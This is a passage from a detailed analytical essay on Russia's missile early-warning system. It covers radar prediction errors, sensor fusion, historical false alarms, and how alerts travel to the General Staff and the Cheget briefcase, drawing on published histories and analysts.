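The larger problem is measuring speed across the beam, which the radar has to infer from changes in direction. According to published figures, Dnepr's error in bearing was about a sixth of a degree, or 6 kilometres at a distance of 2,000. Twenty such measurements over 100 seconds would leave an error of about 45 metres per second in the sideways speed, which would grow to 27 kilometres at impact ten minutes later. Dnepr's error in elevation was about five times larger, so its error along the missile's path was probably worse, though precise distance measurements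 would have reduced it somewhat. On these figures, and considering only the sideways error, Dnepr could usually have distinguished a missile headed for Kozelsk from one headed for Moscow, but not one headed for Tatishchevo from one headed for Saratov.

The prediction quickly becomes more accurate as the radar tracks the missile for longer. If the radar takes measurements at a constant rate, tracking for three times as long cuts the speed error to about a fifth, and that error also has less time to grow before impact. The earliest predictions are therefore the least reliable, but waiting for better ones leaves leaders less time to decide.

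Nobody has published equivalent figures for Voronezh, and a newer radar is not necessarily more precise. A 30-metre antenna at metre wavelengths produces a beam three or four degrees wide, compared with about half a degree for Dnepr's 200-metre face. The Voronezh-DM uses shorter, decimetre wavelengths, which narrow the beam.

The target of a large attack is easier to identify than that of a single warhead. An attacker who wants to destroy silos has to aim at least one warhead at each, so the computer would predict dozens of impacts spread across a missile field. Random errors largely cancel out when it locates the centre of such a group, so with 100 tracks, a 27-kilometre error shrinks to about 3 kilometres. Errors that all the tracks share, such as those from a slightly misaligned antenna, do not shrink. If only two or three warheads were heading for the Saratov region, the computer would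 have little basis for choosing between the silos and the city.

### Known satellites and announced launches

Most of what a warning radar tracks is harmless, so the system first checks each object against a catalogue of objects in orbit. The Soviet Union made this check possible in 1974 by linking its space surveillance centre to the warning and missile-defence radars. According to Yevgeny Gavrilin's *Эпоха «классической» ракетно-космической обороны* (2008), a history by an engineer who worked on these systems, the link greatly reduced the probability of a false warning by letting the system reject satellites that were falling out of orbit and burning up. A falling satellite can cause a false warning because its path does end on the ground, but the catalogue shows that it has been in orbit for months or years.

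The same radars help to maintain the catalogue. *Early warning* notes that the surveillance system uses them to determine the orbits of low satellites. If a radar misses a new satellite or loses track of an old one, the satellite may not match any entry when it next appears.

The second check compares the track with announced launches. In 1988 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to give each other advance notice of strategic missile tests, including the launch and impact areas, and *Blog archive* lists a 2010 post on a similar exchange between Russia and China. A computer could compare a track with these areas instantly, but no public source establishes whether Russia's does so or whether an officer looks up the notice. Either way, the notice has to reach the people on duty, which did not happen with the Norwegian rocket in 1995.

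### Computers and crews

Gavrilin's history is the best public evidence of where Soviet computers did this work. The network that went on duty in 1976 had a new command post computer, the 5E66. In 1980 engineers began developing another computer, the M-13, for the Daryal radars. Later they installed a completely new "combat program" at every Dnepr radar, and in 1989 the system received a new integrated program and a reserve command post at Lukhovitsy, south-east of Moscow.

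This suggests that each radar site turned echoes into tracks and the command post combined them. That would also have been practical, because the communication lines of the 1970s could not easily have carried raw radar signals across the country. Gavrilin does not say which computer calculated the impact points, though. A site could have calculated them for its own tracks, and the command post could then have recalculated them with data from several radars.

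The only public crew figure for Voronezh is 18 people, from Altair's *Woroneż-DM pod Kaliningradem* (2011), and it is unclear whether this means one shift or the whole staff. The same report describes digital components that are more reliable and use less energy, in modules that are easy to replace or upgrade. Much of any reduction in staff could therefore come from easier maintenance rather than automation, as a radar that needs 0.7 megawatts has far less equipment to look after than one that needs 50. The figure also does not show whether anyone at the site has to approve a track before it goes to the main centre.

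Official claims are no more specific on this point. A Russian general quoted by CSIS described the radars as providing "continuous radar monitoring of all directions" from which missiles might come, which is a claim about coverage. Boev's claim that algorithms need only seconds refers to the warning system as a whole. It is plausible, since a modern computer can easily work that fast, but a fast calculation can still be wrong if the radar's track of the missile is poor.

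### The network in August 2026

Some of the radars that would feed these calculations may not be working. Podvig's update of 19 August on Russian Strategic Nuclear Forces (2026) reports that a Ukrainian drone attack in May 2024 appears to have damaged both Voronezh-DM radars at Armavir, in southern Russia, and that outsiders do not know whether they have resumed operation. *Early warning*, on the same website, still lists both as operational. The Voronezh-M at Orsk was reportedly attacked three days later, but it is unclear whether it was damaged. There are no such doubts about the other eight of the eleven Voronezh radars in service. At Olenegorsk, in the Arctic north-west, the new radar looked largely complete in the latest Google Earth image, from 2021, and Podvig is not sure that the old Dnepr there still operates. The main addition is Razvyazka, a space surveillance radar at Chekhov,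 near Moscow, which began work in the summer of 2023 and also supports early warning. Razvyazka and Don-2N, the radar of Moscow's missile defence, can fill some gaps, but Podvig's 2002 study noted that Don-2N gives shorter warning than a radar near the border and has other tasks.

### What can mislead the calculation

Meteors leave trails of electrically charged gas that reflect metre-length radio waves well. The tracking step should reject these trails because they drift slowly with the wind and usually fade within seconds. It should also reject the meteors themselves, which arrive at 11 kilometres per second or more, faster than any ballistic missile. A heavy meteor shower still adds false detections for it to sort through.

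The aurora is more troublesome because it lasts for hours and lies across the northern approaches, the shortest route for missiles from the American interior. Its charged layers return strong, shifting echoes, and if the computer raises the threshold to suppress them, it may miss a warhead behind them. The layers also bend and delay the radar's signal. A badly disturbed upper atmosphere can add more than a kilometre to a distance measured at Dnepr's wavelength. This error is proportional to the square of the wavelength, so at half a metre it is about a tenth as large. According to Gavrilin, Soviet officials commissioned models of the upper atmosphere that covered every possible source of disturbance. Altair's *Plan modernizacji Woroneży* (2021) reports that the Russian company Vympel had an order to modernize three Voronezh sites, including Armavir, between 2025 and 2028, and that the first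 aim was greater resistance to interference, a term that can cover both jamming and natural disturbance.

A space launch produces a false impact point for a different reason: the range formula assumes that the engine has stopped. While a rocket is accelerating towards orbit, the path fitted to its latest position and speed still ends on the ground. At 7.1 kilometres per second the predicted impact is some 10,000 kilometres away, and at about 7.8 the rocket is in orbit and there is no impact. A computer can detect that the engine is still firing by testing for continued acceleration, since the rocket soon pulls ahead of any coasting path. This test can't distinguish a weapon from a research rocket that burns out and falls back to Earth, because both follow ballistic paths.

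A missile separates into several objects. The spent lower stages fall well short, but the last stage follows nearly the same path as the warheads and is often a larger radar target. A computer that counts every track as a warhead would overstate the size of the attack, though it would still locate the threatened area correctly.

Decoys have the same effect. Above the atmosphere, a light balloon and a heavy warhead released together at the same speed follow the same path, so the formula gives them the same impact point. Air resistance separates them only at an altitude of around 100 kilometres, less than a minute before impact. This was a serious problem for missile defence, which has to choose what to shoot at. Gavrilin writes that Moscow's first missile defence system was already outdated when testing finished in 1977, partly because American warheads were protected by many decoys and jamming.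 A warning system can recognize an attack without picking out the real warheads, but it will overestimate the attack's size, and leaders may use that estimate to decide how to respond.

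## How separate detections are combined into a judgment of attack

Under the first Soviet plan, each radar site would have reported missiles directly to the General Staff. Yury Votintsev, who commanded the missile and space defence forces, recalled that planners dropped this idea and in 1965 began building a command post outside Moscow to receive the reports first. His account appears in *Зона ответственности* (2019), compiled by A. F. Pozdeev for the centenary of Votintsev's birth. The command post, at Solnechnogorsk, became the main warning centre, where one sensor's report could be compared with another's before either reached the General Staff.

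The ground stations send the centre launch reports from the satellites, and the radar sites send it tracks with predicted impact points. The centre then has to work out whether a launch report and a track belong to the same missile, whether the missile is part of an attack or a test, how many missiles there are and where they will land. *Solnechnogorsk*, an undated history of the command post on GlobalSecurity.org, lists three things the post has to establish: whether a missile attack is under way, which state launched it, and how badly it threatens Russia's command system and strategic forces. A single warhead aimed at a city would rank low on the last of these, because it would leave the ability to retaliate almost intact.

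### Matching a plume to a track

Russia has not published how its computers match a launch report to a radar track, but a missile's trajectory can be used to test a match. Suppose satellites report a launch from Wyoming at noon, and a missile rises above the horizon of a radar in northern Russia about twelve minutes later. From the radar's track, a computer can calculate where and when the flight began. If the result is Wyoming at noon, within the errors of both sensors, one missile accounts for both reports. If the result is Wyoming at one minute past noon, there are probably two missiles, because a missile covers about 300 kilometres of ground in a minute, far more than the radar's likely error. The test stops working when a whole missile field fires within seconds, so in a large attack the centre can at best match groups of reports to groups of tracks.

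Soviet engineers also had to merge tracks from different radars that were following the same warhead, so that the centre would not count it twice. This was hard because separate institutes had designed the warning radars and the radars of Moscow's missile defence. The two groups of radars gave trajectories in different coordinate systems and used different computers and data links. Votintsev wrote that the programs for reconciling their data took up about 30 per cent of the memory and speed of the command posts' computers. In 1972 Vladislav Repin, the chief designer of the whole system, drew up common rules for combining the data, checking one type of sensor against another and composing the final warning.

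Satellite and radar counts can differ even when the detections are matched correctly, because a satellite detects one plume per missile while a radar tracks each warhead, spent stage and decoy separately. The satellite count is the better guide to how many missiles an enemy has fired.

The centre distinguishes a test from an attack mainly by where the missile was launched and where it is heading. In July 1979 the command post received its first automatic satellite report of an American intercontinental missile, flying from Vandenberg in California to Kwajalein, an atoll in the Pacific. This route did not suggest an attack, since the United States tests missiles from Vandenberg and Kwajalein is thousands of kilometres from Soviet territory. Vladimir Strelnikov, who commanded the warning army at the time, regarded this as the moment when the integrated system was complete. But Podvig calculated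 from orbital data that until early 1981 the satellites' ground tracks lay about 30 degrees too far west for them to detect launches from the operational American missile bases, probably so that engineers could test the software on launches from Vandenberg.

Votintsev credited Repin's team with fully automating how the system received, processed and combined data from different sensors and issued warnings. *Solnechnogorsk* makes the same claim in nearly the same words, so it is probably not independent evidence. Taken literally, the claim means no officer had to approve anything between the sensors and the finished warning. But the automation depended on working data links. In 1976 a power failure cut the command post's coded links to its radar units and to higher command. The duty officer, Lieutenant Colonel Silaev, ordered the units to report detections by voice, and officers at every post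 held telephone receivers to their ears until engineers restored the equipment.

### Krokus

Some accounts call the Soviet warning equipment of this period Krokus. According to Wikipedia's *Main Centre for Missile Attack Warning*, an upgraded warning system of that name came into service in 1978. Podvig's 2002 history covers the same years in detail without using the name. In his account, the satellites officially entered limited service in 1978, and engineers finished connecting the missile-defence radars to the warning system that year. Podvig doubts that the satellites could have done much, because there were never more than two in orbit at a time that year, and he suspects that only their command post really began work. Judging only from the date, Krokus may have been the ground equipment that combined satellite and radar data, or the terminals that passed on the result.

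It is not known whether the new program of 1989 or the later modernization of the command centre replaced Krokus. A description of how Krokus works can therefore be taken to describe only Soviet equipment, unless evidence shows that Russia still uses it.

### What the operators' displays showed in 2012

The most detailed public view of the operators' equipment comes from the eastern ground station near Komsomolsk-on-Amur, which reportedly went on combat duty on 30 April 2012. On his website, Russian Strategic Nuclear Forces, Podvig described the terminals visible in photographs of a visit to the station.

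The terminals divided the watch into seven sectors, apparently one for each planned geostationary satellite (a satellite that stays above one point on the equator). Only one such satellite was working that day. The terminal that Podvig took to be the station's own showed an alarm in one of three threat categories: "single target", "group of targets" or "massive launch". Separate indicators marked a false alarm and interference. The interference indicator probably warned the operator that the data might be unreliable.

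Podvig argues that the command system cannot have depended on warnings of single launches, because the sensors were never reliable against them. A "single target" alarm should therefore have counted for little, and a "massive launch" alarm for a great deal.

The terminal that exchanged data with the central command centre, presumably Solnechnogorsk, had no "massive launch" indicator. For each sector, it displayed the number of targets detected, in up to three digits, and the number confirmed, in only one. Podvig found the single digit odd, since a massive launch would surely involve more than nine missiles. The digit might count something else, such as the satellites that had reported the same launch, but nothing in his description supports this.

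A centre that combines reports can compare numbers with radar tracks or add them across sectors, but it cannot get a definite total from two reports of a "group of targets". The designers may have dropped the label on purpose, so that each station classified what its own satellites had detected and the centre made a new classification from the totals.

The displays suggest that the computer chose the category at the station. Podvig writes that the system "produces" the three options, and an indicator normally shows a machine's output. The false-alarm indicator is harder to explain this way, because a computer that could recognize an alarm as false would have had no reason to raise it. That indicator more plausibly recorded a later judgment by an officer or another command post. "Confirmed" is also ambiguous, because a second satellite, a radar or a person could have done the confirming.

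Two more indicators on the exchange terminal, "imitation" and "real-life work", presumably showed whether the numbers came from a training program. Podvig found this unsettling, because an operator who saw neither light would have to guess whether the attack on the screen was an exercise. The worry was reasonable, given that training data had already set off an alert in 1978. A reader of his post suggested that "imitation" might instead mean decoys, in which case the light would have been part of the attack assessment.

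All this equipment served the satellites that preceded EKS, and Podvig wrote at the time that the new system would certainly use something more modern. The displays are good evidence of how the older system's designers divided work between station and centre, but only weak evidence of how the current system divides it.

A more recent source is a video that the defence ministry released in February 2021 for the system's fiftieth anniversary, apparently filmed at Serpukhov-15. According to The War Zone's *Take A Rare Look Inside Russia’s Doomsday Ballistic Missile Warning System*, information appears on a screen, the operators start to categorize the object and confirm whether the launch is real, and a map then shows the missile's projected path. Dmitry Stefanovich, a Russian arms analyst, identified the scenario as a single missile from the fields around F. E. Warren Air Force Base in Wyoming.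 In the video, people seem to classify the object, or at least approve the classification. But the ministry staged the scene for an anniversary, and would have wanted to show its crews at work even if the classification were automatic.

### Why a second kind of sensor matters

Repin's 1972 design used sensors that worked on different physical principles. Besides satellites and ordinary radars, it included over-the-horizon radars, which bounce radio waves off the upper atmosphere to detect launches thousands of kilometres away. In a computer model, these radars had a 90 per cent chance of detecting a mass launch and a 40 per cent chance of detecting a single missile. But Votintsev admitted that they detected American launches only when conditions over the Arctic were favourable, and Podvig concluded that they never played much of a role in the system. Dual confirmation therefore came to mean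 agreement between satellites and ordinary radars.

Russian descriptions still follow this pattern. A 2021 TASS text, republished by Army Recognition, describes two separate messages. The central command post issues the signal "Attention, Launch, 1st Element" once the satellite data has been checked. Ground radars then track the missile, and if it is flying towards Russia, the command post issues a missile alert to the country's leaders. The text says the whole process takes several minutes. This can only refer to the handling of the data, because a radar in northern Russia cannot detect a missile from Wyoming until about twelve minutes after launch.

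Dual confirmation by satellite and radar cannot be an absolute rule, however. For most of 2015, before the launch of the first Tundra satellite, Russia had no working warning satellites. A computer that required both kinds of evidence could not have reported any attack in those months. Either the software can issue a missile alert on radar data alone, or somebody can change the rule. It is not publicly known who that would be, or whether a satellite report alone could ever be enough.

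An invented example shows how much agreement between sensors is worth. None of its numbers describes the Russian system. Let p be the chance that a massive attack begins in a given hour, here 1 in 100 million. Let f be the chance that a sensor falsely reports a "massive launch" in a given hour. If this happens once in ten years, f is about 1 in 88,000. Let d be the chance that the sensor detects a real attack, here 95 per cent. After one sensor raises an alarm, the probability that the attack is real is

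P = pd / (pd + f)

which comes to about 0.08 per cent. One false alarm in ten years sounds excellent, but in this example an attack comes once in about 11,000 years, so nearly every alarm is false. If a second, independent sensor reports a massive launch in the same hour, the probability becomes

P = pd² / (pd² + f²)

or 98.6 per cent. Now suppose that the sensors are not quite independent, and that the second repeats the first one's errors 1 per cent of the time. The f² in the formula becomes roughly 0.01f, and the probability falls to about 7 per cent.

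| Evidence | Quiet period (p is 1 in 100 million) | Crisis (p is 1 in 100,000) |
|---|---|---|
| One sensor | 0.08% | 45% |
| Two independent sensors | 98.6% | over 99.99% |
| Two sensors, with 1% of errors repeated | 7% | 99% |

In the quiet period, a double alarm is more likely true than false only if the second sensor repeats fewer than about one in 1,260 of the first sensor's errors. Two satellites observing the same sunlit clouds might well share errors more often than that. A satellite and a radar are much less likely to, because sunlight on a cloud does not produce a radar echo.

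Satellites and radars share everything that comes after the sensors, including the centre's software and its training programs. Viktor Ivantsov, the chief designer of the Daryal radar, recalled in the Votintsev book that officials summoned him to Moscow in the summer of 1983 because the warning system had issued a false alarm. A commission cleared his radar and traced the fault to a technical mismatch that arose as engineers added new sensors. Ivantsov may mean the well-known satellite alarm of that year, which Votintsev dates to July and others to September, although he and Votintsev name different chairmen for the commission. If Ivantsov is right about the cause, the fault lay in how the data were combined, where a second sensor gives no protection.

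A second sensor does not help with a real rocket that is not a weapon either, because both sensors would correctly detect it. Requiring two sensors to agree also lowers the chance of detecting a real attack, from 95 to 90 per cent in the example.

The crisis column shows the effect of p, which no sensor measures. An alarm from one sensor is very probably false in a quiet period, but in a crisis the same alarm is about as likely to be real as false. A programmer can enter a value for p, but somebody has to choose it and keep it up to date. It is unknown whether Russian software contains such a value. If it does not, officers have to rely on their own sense of the political situation.

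The example also bears on an argument in Podvig's 2002 history, written when the system was in poor shape. He held that losing sensors had not made a mistaken launch more likely, because the military knew what it had lost and would not rely on what remained. This is right as long as people do adjust. In the quiet period, an alarm from one sensor is about 1,200 times less likely to be true than one from two independent sensors, so an officer who still treated it as confirmed would be badly wrong.

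### What the detection counts leave out

For its anniversary in 2021, the defence ministry announced that the warning system had detected more than 2,000 launches of ballistic missiles, Russian and foreign, and about 1,000 of space rockets since it entered service. That is about 60 launches a year, none of them an attack. The War Zone reports more than 90 detected launches for 2020 alone. Army Recognition gives the same totals since the system entered service but describes the 90 as "combat trainings" that the main centre held. One of the two reports has misstated the announcement.

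Even if the totals are right, they don't show how often the system errs. A system that raised an alarm every hour of every day would also have detected all 3,000 launches. To calculate the rates of missed launches and false alarms, one would need to know how many launches took place and how many alarms were raised when there was no launch.

A few figures in the Votintsev book are more useful because they compare detections with known launches. Valery Alebastrov, a designer of the over-the-horizon radars, describes how Russia disposed of 72 intermediate-range missiles by firing them from near Chita, in Siberia, one every four hours. His modernized experimental radar detected all 72 automatically. (He gives the year as 1995, which must be a slip, because the treaty that required their destruction set a deadline of 1991.) The two operational radars did far worse against American Minuteman missiles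 on test flights, each detecting about 50 to 60 per cent in the better half of the day and only 10 to 15 per cent in the other half.

Expected launches are also easier to detect. By Strelnikov's count, the warning system detected and reported more than 70 Soviet missiles fired from the Norwegian Sea and the Sea of Okhotsk between 1970 and 1980. The crews may well have known about some of these firings in advance, but they would have no such notice of an attack.

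The closest the sources come to a false-alarm rate is Votintsev's statement that the system never issued a false warning from the northern or north-western direction. The disturbed upper atmosphere over the Arctic did produce brief false tracks, and in 1970 he raised the problem with Alexander Mints, whose institute designed the radars. Mints promised that his engineers would do whatever was needed to keep such tracks from becoming warnings. But Votintsev was a commander describing his own forces, and his statement is hard to reconcile with the alert of 1978, unless the radar unit that caused it faced another direction or he did not count training errors. Alebastrov reports that better software cut false alarms about single targets on the over-the-horizon radars by a factor of a hundred, but he does not give the rate before or after.

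### The automatic cue to Moscow's missile defence

Moscow's missile defence may act on the centre's calculations without human approval. *Three Pillars of the Missile Defense System*, a 2024 Russian news item on www1.ru, reports that if "the mathematics show that the launch is combat", the defence activates and launches its interceptors automatically. The site credits Zvezda, the defence ministry's television channel. The claim comes from Alexei Yegorov, a commentator whom the site calls a military expert, rather than from a designer or a document. The item is also imprecise in listing the space surveillance network as the system that sees missiles in space, since that network's main job is to track satellites.

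"Activates" could mean that the missile defence receives an alert, switches to a combat mode or fires. The first reading has good support. According to the 2021 TASS text, the missile defence is alerted straight after the satellite signal, before any radar has tracked the missile, and The War Zone describes the same sequence. The link between early warning and missile defence is also old. Podvig thinks that the main purpose of the first Soviet warning radars was probably to inform Moscow's missile defence, and that the idea of using them to launch before impact came later. A mistaken alert of this kind would do little harm by itself, because the missile-defence radar would only search more closely in one direction.

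There is some evidence for automatic firing, though it is weaker. The same news item quotes Vladimir Zverev, the head of the missile defence command post, as saying that the algorithm does the work and the crew on duty mainly makes sure it functions correctly. He is a better witness than Yegorov, and his account is plausible because a warhead covers the last hundred kilometres in less than a minute, too fast for anyone to choose targets by hand. But he was talking about an exercise, and he does not say whether a commander must first permit the system to fire. Hendrickx implies that someone must, writing that faster processing aboard the Tundra satellites should let operators quickly advise the country's leaders on whether to activate the missile defence.

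These accounts are compatible if the warning centre alerts the missile defence automatically, a person then authorizes it to engage, and the computer runs the interception. This is an inference, and no published document confirms that a person gives the authorization. Yegorov's phrase about the mathematics is also too strong, since one can calculate that an object will land near Moscow but not what it carries or why somebody launched it. Both men were talking only about interceptors, and neither claims that the same calculation can launch Russia's own nuclear missiles.

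## How the alert reaches the General Staff and the Cheget briefcase

Several command posts stand between Russia's warning computers and its nuclear missiles, and in most accounts at least two senior officials must also act before a launch. An alarm must first pass from the warning units to the General Staff. The false satellite alarm of September 1983 shows most clearly how far an alarm can travel along that route without anyone approving it.

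### From the satellite division to the General Staff in 1983

At the time, the Third Early-Warning Army commanded all the Soviet Union's warning and missile-defence units. It belonged to the Air Defence Forces, then a separate service, so an alarm from Serpukhov-15 had to pass through the army's command post and then the air defence command centre before reaching the General Staff.

According to Podvig, the first step was automatic. A computer algorithm generated the alarm, and the system sent it to the army's command post while the crew at Serpukhov-15 was still checking its equipment and software. He is less sure about the other two steps, but writes that the initial alarm "appears" to have gone automatically through the entire chain to the General Staff. The duty officer's judgment that the alarm was false went up the same chain afterwards.

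Two other pieces of evidence support him. The first is Zavaliy's history of the field, which Podvig cites. It indicates that alarms reached the General Staff's post fairly regularly, so its officers must have been used to false alarms. The second is the 1978 alert, which began when the commander of a radar unit ran training data without telling his division or the army. The alarm went to every higher command centre, including the General Staff's, and the army's command post called it off about seven minutes before the simulated missiles were due to land. The alarm probably went out without the army officers' approval and they cancelled it afterwards, though they may have approved it and then changed their minds.

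### Confirm first, or forward first

Podvig does not settle whether lower centres had to confirm every Soviet alarm before it went up, or whether the largest alarms went up at once and were evaluated afterwards. An earlier work, *The Structure and Operations of Strategic Nuclear Forces*, a chapter of a 2001 book that Podvig edited, suggests that the procedure depended on the number of indications of an attack. The command posts of the Air Defence Forces and the General Staff would probably have to confirm a "missile attack" signal from the satellites. If the indications exceeded a certain minimum, the signal might go automatically to the highest levels, and the duty officers at each post would then judge its credibility from all the information they had, including satellite images.

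Such a rule makes sense if the aim is to save time. A country that can absorb one or two warheads and still retaliate loses little by waiting for an officer to confirm a small alarm, whereas a large attack might destroy the command posts within minutes. But the rule also removes the human check from the alarms that would do the most damage if false. The rule is tolerable only if someone higher up still has to validate the alarm before anything irreversible happens.

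The events of 1983 fit the rule only loosely. The computer first reported one launch, then a few minutes later several, which it classed as a missile attack. If the first report went to the General Staff automatically, the minimum was one missile or there was no minimum. If only the later report did, there was a minimum, but a handful of missiles exceeded it.

Ryabikhin describes a separate channel through which the operator can argue that a warning is wrong, which resembles what happened in 1983. In both cases the General Staff receives the computer's alarm and an officer's opinion of it, which may arrive minutes later. Ryabikhin also considers the warning system "quite open" to cyber-attack, unlike the nuclear command system, which can be kept off the internet. He describes no such attack, and the interference he mentions came from the sun. But if somebody inserted a false alarm, automatic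 forwarding would send it to the General Staff just as it would a real one.

### The path under the Aerospace Forces

The evidence for today's chain is much thinner. *Early warning* follows the satellite data only as far as Solnechnogorsk. The Aerospace Forces, which replaced the Air Defence Forces, may have kept the old air defence step at their own command centre. In the 2021 TASS text, the central command post issues a missile alert directly to the country's leaders. The chain may now be shorter, or the news item may have left out steps.

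The alarm presumably now goes up to the National Defence Command and Control Centre. Ryabikhin writes that the centre's nuclear section manages the use of nuclear weapons once the leaders have decided, but he does not describe how warnings get there.

| Link | September 1983 | Today |
|---|---|---|
| Satellite station to warning command post | Automatic | Automatic according to Ryabikhin (2019), who does not date the rule |
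| Warning command post to air defence or Aerospace Forces command | Probably automatic | Unknown, as is whether the step still exists |
| That command to the General Staff | Probably automatic | Unknown |
| General Staff to the leaders | A duty officer validates the alarm and then calls | Probably the same |

The last row is the most important because it is the first point at which Podvig's account definitely requires a person to accept the alarm. He writes that the duty officer contacts the leaders once the General Staff's command centre has received the alarm and "properly validated" it. The rules for validation are not public, so outsiders don't know whether the officer may wait for radar to confirm a satellite alarm, or for how long.

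### Kazbek, Kavkaz and Cheget

Writers often confuse Kavkaz, the Cheget and Kazbek. The leaders talk to each other over Kavkaz, each enters his decision on the Cheget, and Kazbek carries that decision to the nuclear forces. FAS describes Kavkaz as a network of cables, radio signals, satellites and relays. It also calls Kavkaz the heart of Russian command and control, which describes Kazbek better.

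According to a writer named Timoshenko, whose account is relayed by the Russian military blog Russian Defense Policy, the Soviet leadership feared a surprise strike that would leave the General Secretary no time to reach a command post, or no ordinary line for sending orders. The Cheget's designers therefore needed a terminal that worked wherever he was and could connect him with the defence minister and the chief of the General Staff in a conference call. It also had to be simple enough for elderly men to use under extraordinary stress.

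Timoshenko dates the Cheget's introduction to 1983, and the blog names Konstantin Chernenko, who took office in February 1984, as the first leader accompanied by the briefcase and its operators. If both dates are right, Yuri Andropov probably had no Cheget beside him on the night of the false alarm in September 1983. In that case, a call that night would have had to use fixed equipment. The 2001 chapter places Kazbek terminals in the offices of the supreme commander, the defence minister and the chief of the General Staff.

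Ryabikhin says that only these three people have a briefcase, and that the forces receive permission to use nuclear weapons when codes arrive from at least two of them. If he is right, the president cannot give permission alone when both colleagues are out of reach, and permission cannot come from a single faulty or stolen Cheget. Podvig writes that there is no reliable information about exactly who has to be on the call, though it is almost certain that in Soviet times the General Secretary could not order a launch alone.

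Accounts also differ on what starts the call. In Podvig's version, the duty officer uses Kavkaz to bring the leaders into one conversation. According to the 2001 chapter, the satellites' signal in a surprise attack would activate the Kazbek communications system and help switch the command system from regular duty to combat mode. Podvig's later version deserves more weight because it draws on Yarynich's 2003 book, while the chapter relied on a few earlier reports and notes that there is "almost no information" about the command system. Both versions could be true if the signal activates the terminals and the officer then opens the conference.

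According to the same chapter, the Soviet supreme commander could issue the launch order and its codes only after the warning system had transmitted the "missile attack" signal. The designers probably added this requirement to prevent a mistaken decision to launch. For a deliberate first strike, with no enemy missiles to detect, the supreme commander and the defence minister would have had to order the central command post to generate the signal by hand.

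If this is accurate, an automatically forwarded alarm would have removed one of the locks on a launch as well as informing people. However, the chapter uses "missile attack" for two different signals. The first comes from the satellites alone and might be forwarded without confirmation. The second goes out only after radars have confirmed the launches, and the chapter describes this one as necessary for a Russian launch. The chapter also says that radar data alone can produce the confirmed signal, because the satellites do not watch every possible launch area, though the criteria may then be stricter and the tracking time longer. That would explain how Russia could still have issued a warning in 2015, when it had no working satellites. Podvig's 2025 description of the launch procedure does not mention this lock, so it may no longer exist.

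### What appears on the screen

Krokus comes into the chain at this point. The 2001 chapter describes Krokus terminals that belonged to the highest military officers and displayed the scale of the possible attack and the projected impact area of the warheads. FAS also calls Krokus a special notification terminal, and places one in front of the general on duty in January 1995. The FAS account supports the view that Krokus delivered the warning, and suggests that it was still in use three years after the Soviet collapse. Both accounts are more than twenty years old.

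The Cheget seems to have had a different purpose. Ryabikhin and Podvig describe leaders using it to send a code or the preliminary command, and neither mentions a display of incoming missiles. However, an account on the American Nuclear Museum's website says that in 1995 President Boris Yeltsin was "most likely able to see via the cheget" that no full-scale attack was under way. The claim is worded as a guess, and the same account says the exact sequence of events remains unknown.

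On this evidence, the president probably hears the warning data from a duty officer, or from a minister or general with a Krokus terminal or its successor. He would learn the number of missiles and the threatened areas but have little means of checking them. The others on the call could do little more to check the data, because the terminals show only the computer's conclusion about the attack's scale and impact area. They would learn of an officer's doubts only through the conversation, so how firmly the duty officer expresses those doubts may matter more than what the terminals show.

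### Does EKS report directly to the leadership?

In a December 2019 interview with the military newspaper *Krasnaya Zvezda*, Aleksei Krivoruchko, a deputy defence minister, described a warning route that seems to bypass much of this chain. According to RussianSpaceWeb, he said EKS delivered early warnings in real time and round the clock to the Russian leadership and the control facilities of the armed forces.

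A message sent in "real time" could still need an officer's approval, since pressing a key within a few seconds would hardly delay it. Krivoruchko was also talking about trials in which the system had detected 64 ballistic missile launches and 136 space launches, or about one a week since the first Tundra satellite went up in 2015. None of them was an attack. The president is unlikely to have taken a call about each one, so "the leadership" probably meant duty officers who serve it, or a display that somebody watches on its behalf.

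The phrase "round the clock" needs similar caution. The link may have worked at all hours, but only three Tundra satellites were in orbit at the time, and continuous coverage of North America requires four.

Accounts also differ on what Krivoruchko said was special about the system. In Hendrickx's version, he called EKS unique in its ability to relay information in real time to the leadership and the armed forces. In RussianSpaceWeb's version, he said it would be unique in delivering control commands. The first claim is about warnings going up the chain of command, and the second is about orders coming down it. Using the interview as evidence of automatic alerts would require checking the Russian text.

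Other evidence also supports the second meaning. Hendrickx writes that, according to some sources, the full name of EKS is the Integrated Space System for Detection and Battle Management. RussianSpaceWeb gives the same name but ends it with "battle command and control". Hendrickx thinks the satellites may combine missile detection with some of the strategic communications work of the older Molniya satellites. RussianSpaceWeb suggests that they could carry information to missile-defence batteries or launch commands to the strategic missile forces, and could complement or replace Russia's Meridian communications satellites.

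The satellites would suit this work. One Tundra satellite, high over the northern hemisphere, can be in view of a command post near Moscow, missile bases in Siberia and bombers over the Arctic at the same time. A relay in orbit might still work after the cables and radio stations on the ground had been destroyed. It would not be faster than a cable, because the signal would take about a quarter of a second to travel up 38,000 kilometres and back down.

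The involvement of NPO Impuls, which supplies the missile forces' command systems, also points to data transmission. Its 2007 contract for equipment aboard the satellites seems partly to concern protecting the radio link. The company was working with another firm on a system for a later phase of EKS. Hendrickx believes this system is a laser link for geostationary satellites, which Russia had not launched when he wrote.

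It is reasonable to conclude from this that EKS was designed to relay commands as well as detect launches. There is much less support for the idea that a satellite's own detection could trigger a command. A relay transmits whatever a command post gives it, and neither the name nor the contract indicates that the detection software is connected to the command equipment. It is also unclear whether the relay function works. RussianSpaceWeb cites Kometa as stating only that the capabilities of warning satellites would allow their conversion into an information system for strategic weapons.

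### Whether Russia has upgraded Kazbek

Ryabikhin gives the clearest report of new command equipment. He wrote in 2019 that the Strategic Rocket Forces, which operate Russia's land-based intercontinental missiles, had adopted a fourth generation of their automated command system along with the Yars missile. The first elements of a fifth generation, which would send combat orders directly to the launchers, were due to be introduced after 2016.

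This may or may not be an upgrade of Kazbek. Ryabikhin gives Kazbek as the name of the system for all the nuclear forces, but he counts generations only for the Rocket Forces. He describes the equipment as "scheduled", so it may not have arrived. Direct transmission would shorten the time between an order and a launch and bypass the command posts in between, but it would not change how a warning reaches the president, because his description concerns the part of the chain below the leaders.

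The move to the National Defence Command and Control Centre in 2014 affected the upper part of the chain, presumably by changing where the duty officer sits and what equipment he uses. Russia may well have replaced the Cheget's electronics too, after some forty years, but there is no good public evidence of a new model or new rules for its use.

### The Norwegian rocket of January 1995

The only warning said to have brought the Chegets into use came on 25 January 1995. At 9:24 a.m. Moscow time, American and Norwegian scientists launched a Black Brant XII rocket from Andøya in northern Norway to study the northern lights. It flew towards the North Pole and climbed to about 1,500 kilometres, the height an intercontinental missile reaches on an efficient path. A flight that high lasts a little over twenty minutes.

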